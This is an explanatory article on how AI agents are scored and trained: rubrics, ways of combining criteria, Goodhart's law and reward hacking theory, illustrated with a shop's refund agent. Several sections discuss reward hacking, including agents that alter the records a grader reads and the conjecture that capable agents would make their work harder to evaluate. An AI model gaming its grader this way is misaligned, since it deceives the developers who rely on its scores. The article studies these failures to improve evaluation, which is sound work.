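# Task-specific criteria and composite scores in training and evaluating AI agents

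## What an evaluation objective is and the choices behind it

An evaluation objective is the score people use to train an AI system, choose between systems, or judge whether a system does its work well. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps, usually with tools such as a database or a payment service, so its score has to represent a whole piece of work. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a task as the states of the world that an agent should bring about or avoid. People can rarely observe all of those states, so they use a score they can measure as a proxy for the target, which is what they want. To build the proxy, they choose which criteria to check and how to turn the verdicts into a score, though they often treat these as one choice.

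### From a refund request to a score

A customer of an online shop demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase and threatens to leave bad reviews, but the shop's policy allows refunds only within 14 days. This case comes from *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring method) for how language models deal with upset people. Suppose the shop uses an agent that can look up orders, read the policy, issue refunds and transfer a conversation to a member of staff. Under the policy, the agent should decline the refund, explain why, and offer whatever the policy does allow.

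An agent's trajectory is the record of everything it does during a task, including its messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. The two can differ. For example, an agent may tell a customer that it has declined a request for money when it has already sent the money.

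A grader turns a trajectory or its outcome into a verdict. A short program can check the payment records. Whether the agent explained the 14-day limit clearly is harder to check with a program, so a person or a second language model reads the conversation and judges. Each condition a grader checks is a criterion, and a weighted list of criteria for one task is a rubric.

### How a score changes an agent

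The most direct route is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and an algorithm reinforces the behaviour that scored well. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) trained an agent in the simulated support department of a fictional computer parts seller, where some tasks depend on whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The model made 16 attempts at each task. A language model judged the final response of each attempt against an expert-written rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria that the response met. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each attempt with the others at the same task and adjusted the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

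That comparison uses only the reward. If a rubric for the refund case gives credit for a warm tone but has no criterion on the purchase date, two attempts that differ only in whether the agent looked up the date earn the same reward. Training therefore does not reinforce looking it up.

Developers can also use a score to select an agent without changing any model's parameters. A shop that tries five models with twenty versions of a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring combination is selecting for the criteria included in the score. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish this kind of ranking from a builder's routine check that a change has not broken anything. They add that organisations use evaluation results to decide whether to deploy a system, withdraw it or give it more autonomy. For example, a shop might let an agent issue refunds unsupervised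 based on a single score.

An evaluation objective also directs the developers' own effort. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations use measurements to steer resources and further training. If the measurement is poor, the extra training may amount to teaching to the test. Drawing on its work on web search, Anthropic notes that a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, if every customer in the refund agent's test suite deserves the money back, the engineers have an incentive to build an agent that always grants refunds.

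One grader often does several of these jobs. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a service the company is phasing out, describes the same kinds of grader for evaluation and reinforcement learning. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one judge model both for comparisons during training and for final results on CL-Bench, one of its benchmarks. This saves work, but a mistake in the grader can affect what the agent learns and go unnoticed in the evaluation, which repeats the mistake.

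### Where the criteria come from

A generic criterion applies unchanged to many different tasks. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, scores the quality of a chat on five such criteria: language (20 percent of the mark), human-like warmth (25), accurate and relevant content (25), user satisfaction (15) and compliance with instructions (15). None of them mentions a task-specific rule such as a refund window. An agent that gives a wrong refund could lose marks for accuracy or compliance, but only if the judge notices the error.

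A task-specific criterion comes from knowing what it takes to do a particular task, or type of task, well. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a response should point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. For the refund request, the criteria might be that the agent checks the purchase date before it decides, pays nothing out, states the 14-day limit, and promises nothing that the policy rules out. Whoever writes such a list has to know the work, whether from experience or from a task analysis (a systematic description of the task's goals, steps, decisions and points of failure).

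Even a task-specific criterion may not be specific enough. Anthropic gives example graders for an agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund, and one of them checks that the shop's system shows the refund as processed. That check is right when the customer is entitled to the money, but for the customer at day 35 it would reward a breach of policy.

There is still a serious case for generic criteria. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation between a health agent and a simulated patient. The paper contrasts this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where only 14 percent of the criteria can be reused across cases. A physician has to write new criteria for each new HealthBench case, but not for a new PatientAgentBench scenario. The PatientAgentBench criteria draw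 on clinicians' knowledge and are detailed enough to cover, for example, whether the agent establishes how urgent a complaint is. They apply to every conversation but are specific to primary care, so generic and task-specific criteria differ only in degree.

El Filali and Bedar criticize the far end of the scale. They argue that a "helpfulness" score measures whether a response seems helpful, often without any check that it is correct or that the task got done. For example, an agent that pays out at day 35 will seem very helpful to the customer.

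### How the verdicts become a score

An aggregation rule combines the verdicts on several criteria. The most common rules either add up the verdicts or require every criterion to be met.

HealthBench combines its criteria by adding points. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. The grader sums the points for every criterion the response meets and divides by the highest possible total (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Points from one criterion can therefore make up for a failure on another.

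The customer-service benchmark of Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, requires everything at once. Its retail tasks include returns and exchanges under a written policy. One check compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and another looks for the necessary information in the agent's messages. Each yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

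r = r_action × r_output

A zero on either check makes the whole reward zero.

| | Added into one number | Jointly required |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic criteria** | *SAGE*: five weighted chat qualities, 0 to 100 | SWE-bench Verified: the failing tests now pass and no existing test breaks |
| **Task-specific criteria** | HealthBench: points for physicians' criteria, mostly written for one conversation | τ-bench: correct final database and necessary information, both |

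SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, does not quite fit its cell in the table. Its rule is generic because it is the same for every task, but the tests differ from one bug to the next.

Mehta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that choosing criteria is separate from choosing how to combine them. They used the same expert criteria in training and in the published pass rate, but averaged them for training and counted a task as passed only if every criterion was met for the pass rate. A rubric can therefore be entirely task-specific and still produce one composite score. They averaged during training because their algorithm learns from differences between attempts. Under an all-or-nothing rule, 16 attempts that each missed one criterion would all score zero, leaving the algorithm no differences to learn from. OpenAI similarly recommends a smooth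 score over a pass/fail one.

Adding scores is convenient, but it can hide which criteria were meant to be requirements. OpenAI recommends combined graders for answers whose correctness depends on several things being true. Its worked example averages a name check and an email check. The email has to be exactly right, yet an answer with the wrong email can still earn up to half the marks. Multiplying the two scores or taking their minimum, which the formula language also allows, would have made the email a real requirement.

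A scoring rule can also combine weights with automatic fails. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI companions to people who care for relatives, weights its dimensions but fails a system for certain failures, whatever its total score. A shop could likewise fail any agent that issues an unauthorised refund.

The remaining option is to report each result separately. Vatanparvar and colleagues publish pass rates for each of six dimensions alongside an overall mark, and they illustrate why with two hypothetical agents. Both use their tools without a technical error, but one books the patient an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are, while the other asks first and arranges an urgent telehealth visit. The two deserve equal marks for workflow but very different marks for safety. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a common trade-off between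 the share of requests that customers resolve without a human and their willingness to recommend the service. Separate figures show this trade-off, but a manager choosing between two models still has to decide which measure matters more, and a training algorithm like the one above needs a single reward.

### Criteria, tasks and benchmarks

Evaluators can combine scores across the criteria within a task, the tasks within a benchmark, and the benchmarks within an index, such as a single figure that blends results on customer service, coding and medical advice. The rule for combining scores can differ between these levels. In τ-bench, an agent that wrongly pays one refund gets zero for that task, even if it does everything else in the task correctly. But Yao and colleagues average the rewards across tasks, so success on other tasks can compensate for that failure, and an agent that succeeds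 on nine others still scores 0.9.

HealthBench adds at both levels, but published descriptions differ on when scores are clipped. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can have a negative score, every conversation counts equally in the mean, and only the mean is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* clips each response instead. If two conversations score −0.5 and 0.9, the first procedure gives 0.2. The second gives 0.45 because it raises the −0.5 to 0, which hides how bad that conversation was.

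Composites of this kind are older than AI agents. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a test for Marine infantry riflemen that combined twelve duty areas into a core score, with land navigation weighted three times as heavily as hand grenades. The core made up 60 percent of the total, live rifle fire 25 percent and a set of more advanced tasks 15 percent, so nobody could tell from the total alone whether a rifleman threw grenades well.

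When an agent attempts the same task several times, evaluators also have to choose whether to require success on every attempt or on at least one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, while its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98 percent. The higher figure suits a programmer who can discard failed drafts, while a shop handling refunds should use the lower one.

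### Deficiency and contamination

Psychologists who study job performance have long had names for two ways a proxy can differ from the goal it stands for. They use "criterion" for the whole measure of performance, while AI researchers who write rubrics usually mean a single condition, but the ideas also apply to AI evaluation. The National Research Council starts from Robert Thorndike's "ultimate criterion" of 1949, the complete final goal of a selection or training programme, which any real measure only approximates. Criterion deficiency is the part of that goal that the measure leaves out or underrepresents. Criterion contamination is the part of the measure that reflects something other than the goal. Grades from military training courses can have both problems, since written tests may leave out the handling of equipment and may favour recruits with stronger verbal skills than the job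 demands.

Suppose the shop grades its agent with one check, that no refund has gone out to the customer at day 35. The check is correct but badly deficient, because an agent that invented a false reason for refusing, or never replied at all, would pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own benchmark, where an agent can earn full reward after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

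Suppose the shop grades by the customer's mood at the end of the conversation. In *EIBench*, the reward follows the simulated customer's emotional state, and mood is part of the target because the benchmark is about managing emotions. For a shop that wants its policy applied correctly, much of that signal is contamination. An agent that rightly declines a request loses marks if the policy angers the customer, and would probably gain them by giving in. Whether the measurement is sound depends on its purpose, so the shop has to state what it wants before anyone can judge it.

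Graders also introduce contamination. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its judge not to let a high score on one dimension inflate another, so that fluent prose does not earn credit for policy compliance. It also instructs the judge to consider only information that the agent could see. If the order system returned the wrong purchase date, a mistaken refund is the system's fault. The textbook glossary *Terms to Remember* counts random error as contamination too, which would include a judge model grading the same conversation differently on two runs.

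*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), summarises two further faults that Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor listed in a 1950 paper, which underlies much of this vocabulary. One is unequal scale units. *SAGE* awards 3, 6 or 9 points for language, so going from poor to acceptable grammar earns as much as going from acceptable to perfect, though a shop may care only about the first improvement. The other is distortion, which means combining the criteria with the wrong weights. *SAGE* gives human-like warmth a weight of 25 percent and compliance with instructions 15 percent. Those weights may suit a general measure of chat quality, but they are strange priorities for deciding refunds.

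A flaw in an evaluation objective does not always change a decision. The National Research Council notes that contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor is correlated with whatever people use to predict performance. Similarly, when a shop compares models, marks for warmth don't affect the ranking if all the candidates write equally warmly, but they can put the warmest model first even if it is also the most careless with dates. Training is riskier than comparison because the agent can learn to produce more of whatever earns the marks. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once people optimise for it, describes this risk.

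## Why optimising a proxy can damage its target

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

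Goodhart's own version is more useful for AI agents than the popular one because it concerns a relation observed between two things before anyone tried to change either. Suppose a shop reviews a thousand conversations and finds that its refund agent's scores rise and fall with the correctness of its decisions. The shop then trains the agent on the score. The trained agent's conversations will differ from the original thousand, so the score may no longer track correctness. The relation may still hold for quite a while, though, and the popular version wrongly suggests that it fails at once.

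El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far only stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that rare but enormous gaps make harm more likely. A judge model whose scores are usually a few points off may therefore be less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but greatly overrates any message containing a certain phrase.

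### Four ways the relation breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by mechanism. The simplest is regressional: the score equals true quality plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for lucky noise. If a shop tests a hundred configurations of its refund agent, the winner is probably good and probably also lucky. Gao and colleagues give the expected size of the disappointment. When quality and noise follow independent bell curves and the noise averages zero, the real part of the winner's lead is

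Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When true quality and measurement error have equal variances, a configuration that tests 20 points above average is really about 10 points above it. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless, since the shop still does better by picking the top scorer than by picking at random.

Extremal failures are worse. Among agents that look up between one and five records before deciding on a refund, those that look up more may well make better decisions. If the shop rewards every lookup, it may end up with an agent that makes two hundred and keeps the customer waiting. The relation held only in the range where people had observed it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

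A causal failure occurs when a developer optimises something that accompanies good work but does not cause it. Suppose agents that read the refund policy tend to quote it and to decide correctly. A developer notices the pattern and instructs the agent to quote the policy in every message. The agent then quotes the policy more often but decides no better, because reading the policy caused both the quotations and the correct decisions.

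Adversarial failures require a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a shop grades its agent on customers' mood at the end of a conversation, customers could feign anger until they get a refund. The agent can also be the second party, for instance by altering the record that the grader reads. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not hold once models could use them. Developers have since caught agents cheating in this way, as a later section describes.

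The categories overlap in practice but call for different remedies. For example, a larger test suite reduces noise but does little to stop an agent from editing its own records.

### When a proxy can do no harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for optimisation never to make things worse. Their definition compares policies. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a target are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

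J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_target(π) > J_target(π′)

In words, a switch from π to π′ raises the score and harms the work. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more. A proxy can also be unhackable when it ignores differences in value, such as when it gives 1 point for each room and the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

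A small change can make these safe cases unsafe. If the robot can act at random, for example, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 points on the proxy and a true value of 1. One that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy while doing less of true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each situation multiplied by the reward for doing so. Each reward function therefore has a single direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. If the directions for the proxy and the target differ at all, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the target. Over all policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable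 only if it ranks them exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered, because those sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

For a finite list of policies, however, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the target and still distinguishes between policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the original theorem, which fails when the policies' frequencies all lie on one line.) A shop that chooses among a hundred fixed configurations is in this position, whereas training that adjusts probabilities in small steps is closer to the case of all policies. The existence of an unhackable proxy does not guarantee that the shop's own score is unhackable.

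The definition is very strict, as its authors admit. It counts a pair as hackable even if no training run would ever reach the offending policies. In their example, a robot might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would have a low score and enormous true value, so it would make the pair hackable even though it is no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and asks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and sets a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference. That comparison is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether a round of training made the agent worse. The general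 theorem rules out a blanket guarantee but does not show how often harm occurs.

### How far the score can rise before the target falls

Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on faulty, hand-written reward functions in several simulated environments. Reward hacking appeared in five of the nine settings. In some cases, the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who watched only the early part of such a run would have had no warning.

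Gao and colleagues measured the curve for reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its judgments as the target. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

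They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, involves no training: a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. To put a number on the amount of optimisation they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the target score followed

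R(d) = d(a − bd)

where zero is the average score of the unoptimised model, a sets how fast the target improves at first, and b sets how fast the gains erode. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. The target rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to zero at d = 10, and is worse than the starting point after that.

Those values of a and b are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while the largest experiment used 60,000, a d of about 3.2. The formula fitted well up to that point, including above n = 1,000, where the researchers tested it on data they had not used to choose it. A different curve, d(a − b log d), fitted better for reinforcement learning.

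The shape of the curve also helps identify the mechanism. Simple regressional failure would make the target rise more slowly than the proxy, but never fall. The target did fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal failure, meaning that optimisation pushed the answers outside the range the proxy had been trained to score. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. Surprisingly, larger language models did not overoptimise more than smaller ones, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

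This evidence is dated because it comes from models of the GPT-3 generation, which wrote single answers without tools. The target was another model's score, so the experiment could not capture any difference between that score and what people want. The qualitative finding, that a score can be a good guide for the first part of a training run and a bad one for the rest, has held up best.

### A geometric account and a rule for stopping

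Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same geometry that makes proxies hackable to explain why a target can improve at first and then get worse. The action frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, because frequencies cannot be negative and must sum to a fixed total. Training on a proxy moves the agent through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The target improves too if that direction is within 90 degrees of the one that raises the target fastest. When the agent reaches a face, it can no longer move in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the target.

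In a toy example, a shop's agent splits its time equally between writing warm messages, checking records and idling. Each unit of time is worth 2 to the shop if spent on checking, 1 if spent on warm messages and 0 if spent idling, so the starting value is 1. The proxy score instead gives 2 for warm messages, 1 for checking and 0 for idling. The quickest way to raise the score is to replace idling with warm messages, which also raises the shop's value to 1.33. Once there is no idle time left, the agent can only write more warm messages by checking less. The score keeps rising, but the shop's value falls, returning to 1 when the agent spends all its time on warm messages.

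Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and target. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward, per unit of distance moved, falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the toy case the angle is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87 percent of the steepest gain. The gain halves when the idle time runs out, so the rule stops training at that point, at a value of 1.33. This prevents the decline but doesn't correct the score, and the agent is still well short of the best possible value of 2, which it would reach by spending all its time on checking.

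The researchers tested this explanation in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated ones, with pairs of rewards that differed by varying amounts. The target rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This is because it guards against every target within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept improving. The rule makes sense where a decline would do serious harm. It also requires knowing θ. In the toy case, a developer who wrongly believed the score to be within 25 degrees of the target would set the threshold at 42 percent and let training continue into the decline.

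### Effort moves to what the score covers

In the toy case, the harm came from running out of time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the same problem in the workplace. They showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, workers whose pay depends on measurements shift effort from the parts that are hard to measure to the parts that are easy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies their model to AI, with the developer as employer and the AI agent as worker.

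Wang and Huang start from assumptions that they think nobody working on AI alignment could deny. They assume that the quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions and that the evaluation does not cover all of them. They also assume that the agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would achieve nothing, and that its effort, which for an AI means computation, is limited. A fifth assumption, about tools, matters only for a later claim.

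The mathematics needs several more assumptions, and these are easier to deny. The developer's target is a weighted sum of the qualities. Each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, with diminishing returns. And the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of its own, in which the effective weight of a quality is

λr + (1 − λ)w if the score covers it, and (1 − λ)w if not

Here w is the quality's value to the developer, r is its weight in the score, and λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the score drives. The remainder, 1 − λ, is how much the agent pursues the developer's goal for its own sake. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

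Suppose a refund agent has 100 units of effort to divide between warmth, clarity and checking records. The shop values all three equally (w = 1), and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The score covers warmth and clarity (r = 1 for each) but leaves out checking. The score drives 80 percent of the agent's behaviour (λ = 0.8).

The best split of effort is equal, but the agent's effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 each for warmth and clarity, and only 0.2 for checking. With square-root returns, the agent does best by these weights when it divides its effort in proportion to their squares, 1 : 1 : 0.04.

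| | Best split | Split under the score |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on warmth | 33.3 | 49.0 |
| Effort on clarity | 33.3 | 49.0 |
| Effort on checking | 33.3 | 2.0 |
| Measured total (warmth + clarity) | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| True value (all three) | 17.3 | 15.4 |

The measured total rises by about 21 percent while true value falls by about 11 percent. On a dashboard, this would look like a clear success. Warmth and clarity do matter, and the score weights them by exactly what they are worth to the shop. Job performance researchers would call the score deficient, because it omits something that matters, but not contaminated, because everything it includes is relevant.

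Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in their model whenever the score leaves out a quality and λ lies between 0 and 1. To predict which qualities will suffer, they propose an index, the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight. Here the index is 1 for warmth and clarity and 0.2 for checking, so it correctly identifies checking as the quality at risk. However, they are wrong to say that a measured quality receives too little effort whenever its index is below 1, because what matters is how its index compares with those of the other qualities. If the shop lowers the reward weights for warmth and clarity to 0.9, the index for each drops to 0.92, but each still gets about 49 units of effort, more than the ideal 33.3.

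### Where the argument gives way

The distortion depends heavily on the assumption that each quality is affected only by the effort spent on it. An agent often has to look up an order before it can explain a decision clearly, so effort on clarity also produces some checking. In the worked case, if 10 percent of the effort on warmth and clarity also counts towards checking, the loss shrinks from 11 percent to about 4 percent of the best achievable value. Above roughly 27 percent, even an ideal agent would devote no separate effort to checking, so the agent trained on the score chooses the same split and the loss is zero. This contradicts Wang and Huang, who accept that such links soften the distortion but maintain that some neglect persists as long as the link is imperfect. A narrow score can be fully adequate when measured and unmeasured qualities are complements, meaning that effort on one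 also produces the other.

Leaving a criterion out of a score is most dangerous when it complements the others, meaning that they depend on it for their value. A warm, clear message announcing the wrong decision is of little use. If the value of the work is the geometric mean of the three qualities (the cube root of their product) instead of their sum, the same 49–49–2 split reduces its value to the shop by 29 percent. An agent that partly shared the shop's goal would then neglect checking somewhat less, but the general point still holds.

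The model also shows why a weaker incentive can work better than a stronger one. Lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the loss of true value from 11 percent to about 4 percent. With λ at 1, the agent stops checking and the loss reaches 18 percent. Since total effort is fixed at 100, the score can only redirect it, and any increase in the incentive reduces true value.

Real training is also supposed to make an agent more capable. Under the distorted split, total effort would have to grow by 26 percent, from 100 to about 126 units, for the shop to do as well as it would with 100 units well divided. Strong incentives are therefore worthwhile when an agent has a lot to learn and the qualities it neglects are few or improve anyway. They are not worthwhile for an agent that already works hard and takes care over things nobody measures. Experiments on training with rubrics provide some evidence about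 which description fits current agents.

Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that evaluation coverage tends to zero as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent used it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. If a constant fraction α of all pairs interact, T tools bring at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

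qualities. With α = 0.2 and one check per tool, an evaluator covers 10 of 19 qualities for an agent with 10 tools, and 100 of 1,090 for an agent with 100. Coverage falls from 53 percent to 9 percent, and it keeps falling unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of the number of tools.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. If each tool interacts with only four others, T tools bring 3T qualities, and one check per tool covers a third of them however large T is. The argument also assumes that every quality takes at least some fixed amount of resources to evaluate. But a single comparison of the shop's final database with the correct one, as in *τ-bench*, can catch mistakes from many pairs of tools at once. Finally, the argument counts all qualities equally, so the checks could cover a tiny fraction of them and still include nearly everything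 that matters to the shop.

Lower coverage also doesn't always mean more harm. Wang and Huang infer from their earlier proof that distortion grows as coverage falls, but the proof establishes only that some distortion exists. If the worked case is extended to a large number of equally valued qualities, with the reward weight still at 1 for each one the score covers, the loss of true value peaks at about 25 percent when the score covers a sixth of them. At 1 percent coverage the loss is below 7 percent, because the few measured qualities take up only a fifth of the agent's effort. If the total reward instead stays constant and is concentrated on fewer and fewer qualities, the loss grows as coverage falls, and at 1 percent coverage it is about 88 percent. The danger comes from attaching a large reward to a small part of the work.

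They also reject the idea that one judge could assess an entire trajectory, arguing that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. But a single number can reflect many qualities. In their own model, the developer's target is a single number, and an evaluator that reported it accurately would cause no distortion. A composite score does make it hard to see what went wrong, and an accurate one is difficult to build. But it misdirects the agent by omitting qualities or weighting them wrongly, not by combining them into one number.

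The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes a good one, which is to give the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. It also conjectures, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. If so, adding criteria would become less effective as agents improved.

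### What the word "proxy" does not explain

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that observing that a score is only a proxy explains very little about why optimising it can damage its target. All proxies leave something out or simplify something, and many are still useful. An explanation has to identify the conditions under which leaving something out does harm.

Neth examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features and the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature always uses more of them. Maximising the proxy therefore drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

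This result concerns the omitted features and does not yet show that the target suffers. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition called compactness, which Neth finds both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, two features are equally valuable and the proxy covers one of them. From a starting point of 2 and 2, with a total value of 4, fully optimising the proxy leads to about 4.25 and 0, a slight improvement. From 3 and 3, it leads to the same place, and nearly a third of the value is lost. The condition is too strong because it excludes any target whose value has a lower limit, though proxies can obviously fail in those cases too.

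Neth suggests two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best achievable state, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, at least one omitted feature is so important that losing it entirely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved, so maximising the proxy eventually does worse than doing nothing.

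Suppose the score drives all of the refund agent's behaviour, so that it spends 50 units each on warmth and clarity and none on checking, for a true value of 14.1. This is a serious loss for a shop whose previous agent divided 100 units equally among the three qualities, with a value of 17.3, but a large improvement for a shop whose previous agent managed only 10 units on each, with a value of 9.5.

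So a critic of a score has to show more than that it is incomplete. The omitted quality must compete with the measured ones for effort, and it must be important enough, relative to what the agent already does, that losing it outweighs the gains. Showing either requires studying the task. Neth's results also concern the long run, when optimisation has gone as far as it can, so they don't rule out using a proxy for a while and then replacing it or stopping. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because a developer has to notice that the real work is getting worse while the score is still going up, and the decline may be slow to appear or have other causes.

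## Adding a task's criteria into one score

A rubric can include everything the shop cares about and still give the worse agent the higher score, because of the rule that combines its criteria. The usual rule is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is 1 when the agent meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, the score is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Negative weights, like those in HealthBench, stay out of the denominator.

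### How one criterion pays for another

Suppose the shop's rubric for refund requests has three essentials, worth 3 points each: check the customer's identity, check whether the purchase is eligible for a refund, and record the decision. Five courtesies, such as a greeting and an apology, are worth 1 point each, for a total of 14 points. An agent that does only the three essentials scores 9/14. An agent that skips the eligibility check but does everything else scores 11/14, because the courtesy points more than compensate for the missing check. A shop that picks the agent with the higher score will therefore pick one that will eventually refund a customer at day 35.

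The shop can keep its criteria and weights but change the rule for combining them. It puts the essentials in one group worth 9 points and the courtesies in another worth 5, and an agent earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group. The terse agent still scores 9/14, but the careless one drops to 5/14. The table adds two stricter rules and three more agents.

| What the agent does | Weighted sum | Two all-must-hold groups | Essentials as a gate, then a sum | All eight required |
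|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentials only | 9/14 | 9/14 | 9/14 | 0 |
| All but the eligibility check | 11/14 | 5/14 | 0 | 0 |
| Essentials and four courtesies | 13/14 | 9/14 | 13/14 | 0 |
| Courtesies only | 5/14 | 5/14 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping also produces odd scores. An agent that misses one courtesy loses the points for all five, and the careless agent scores no higher than one that is only polite. The gate suits this shop best, but someone has to decide which criteria belong in it.

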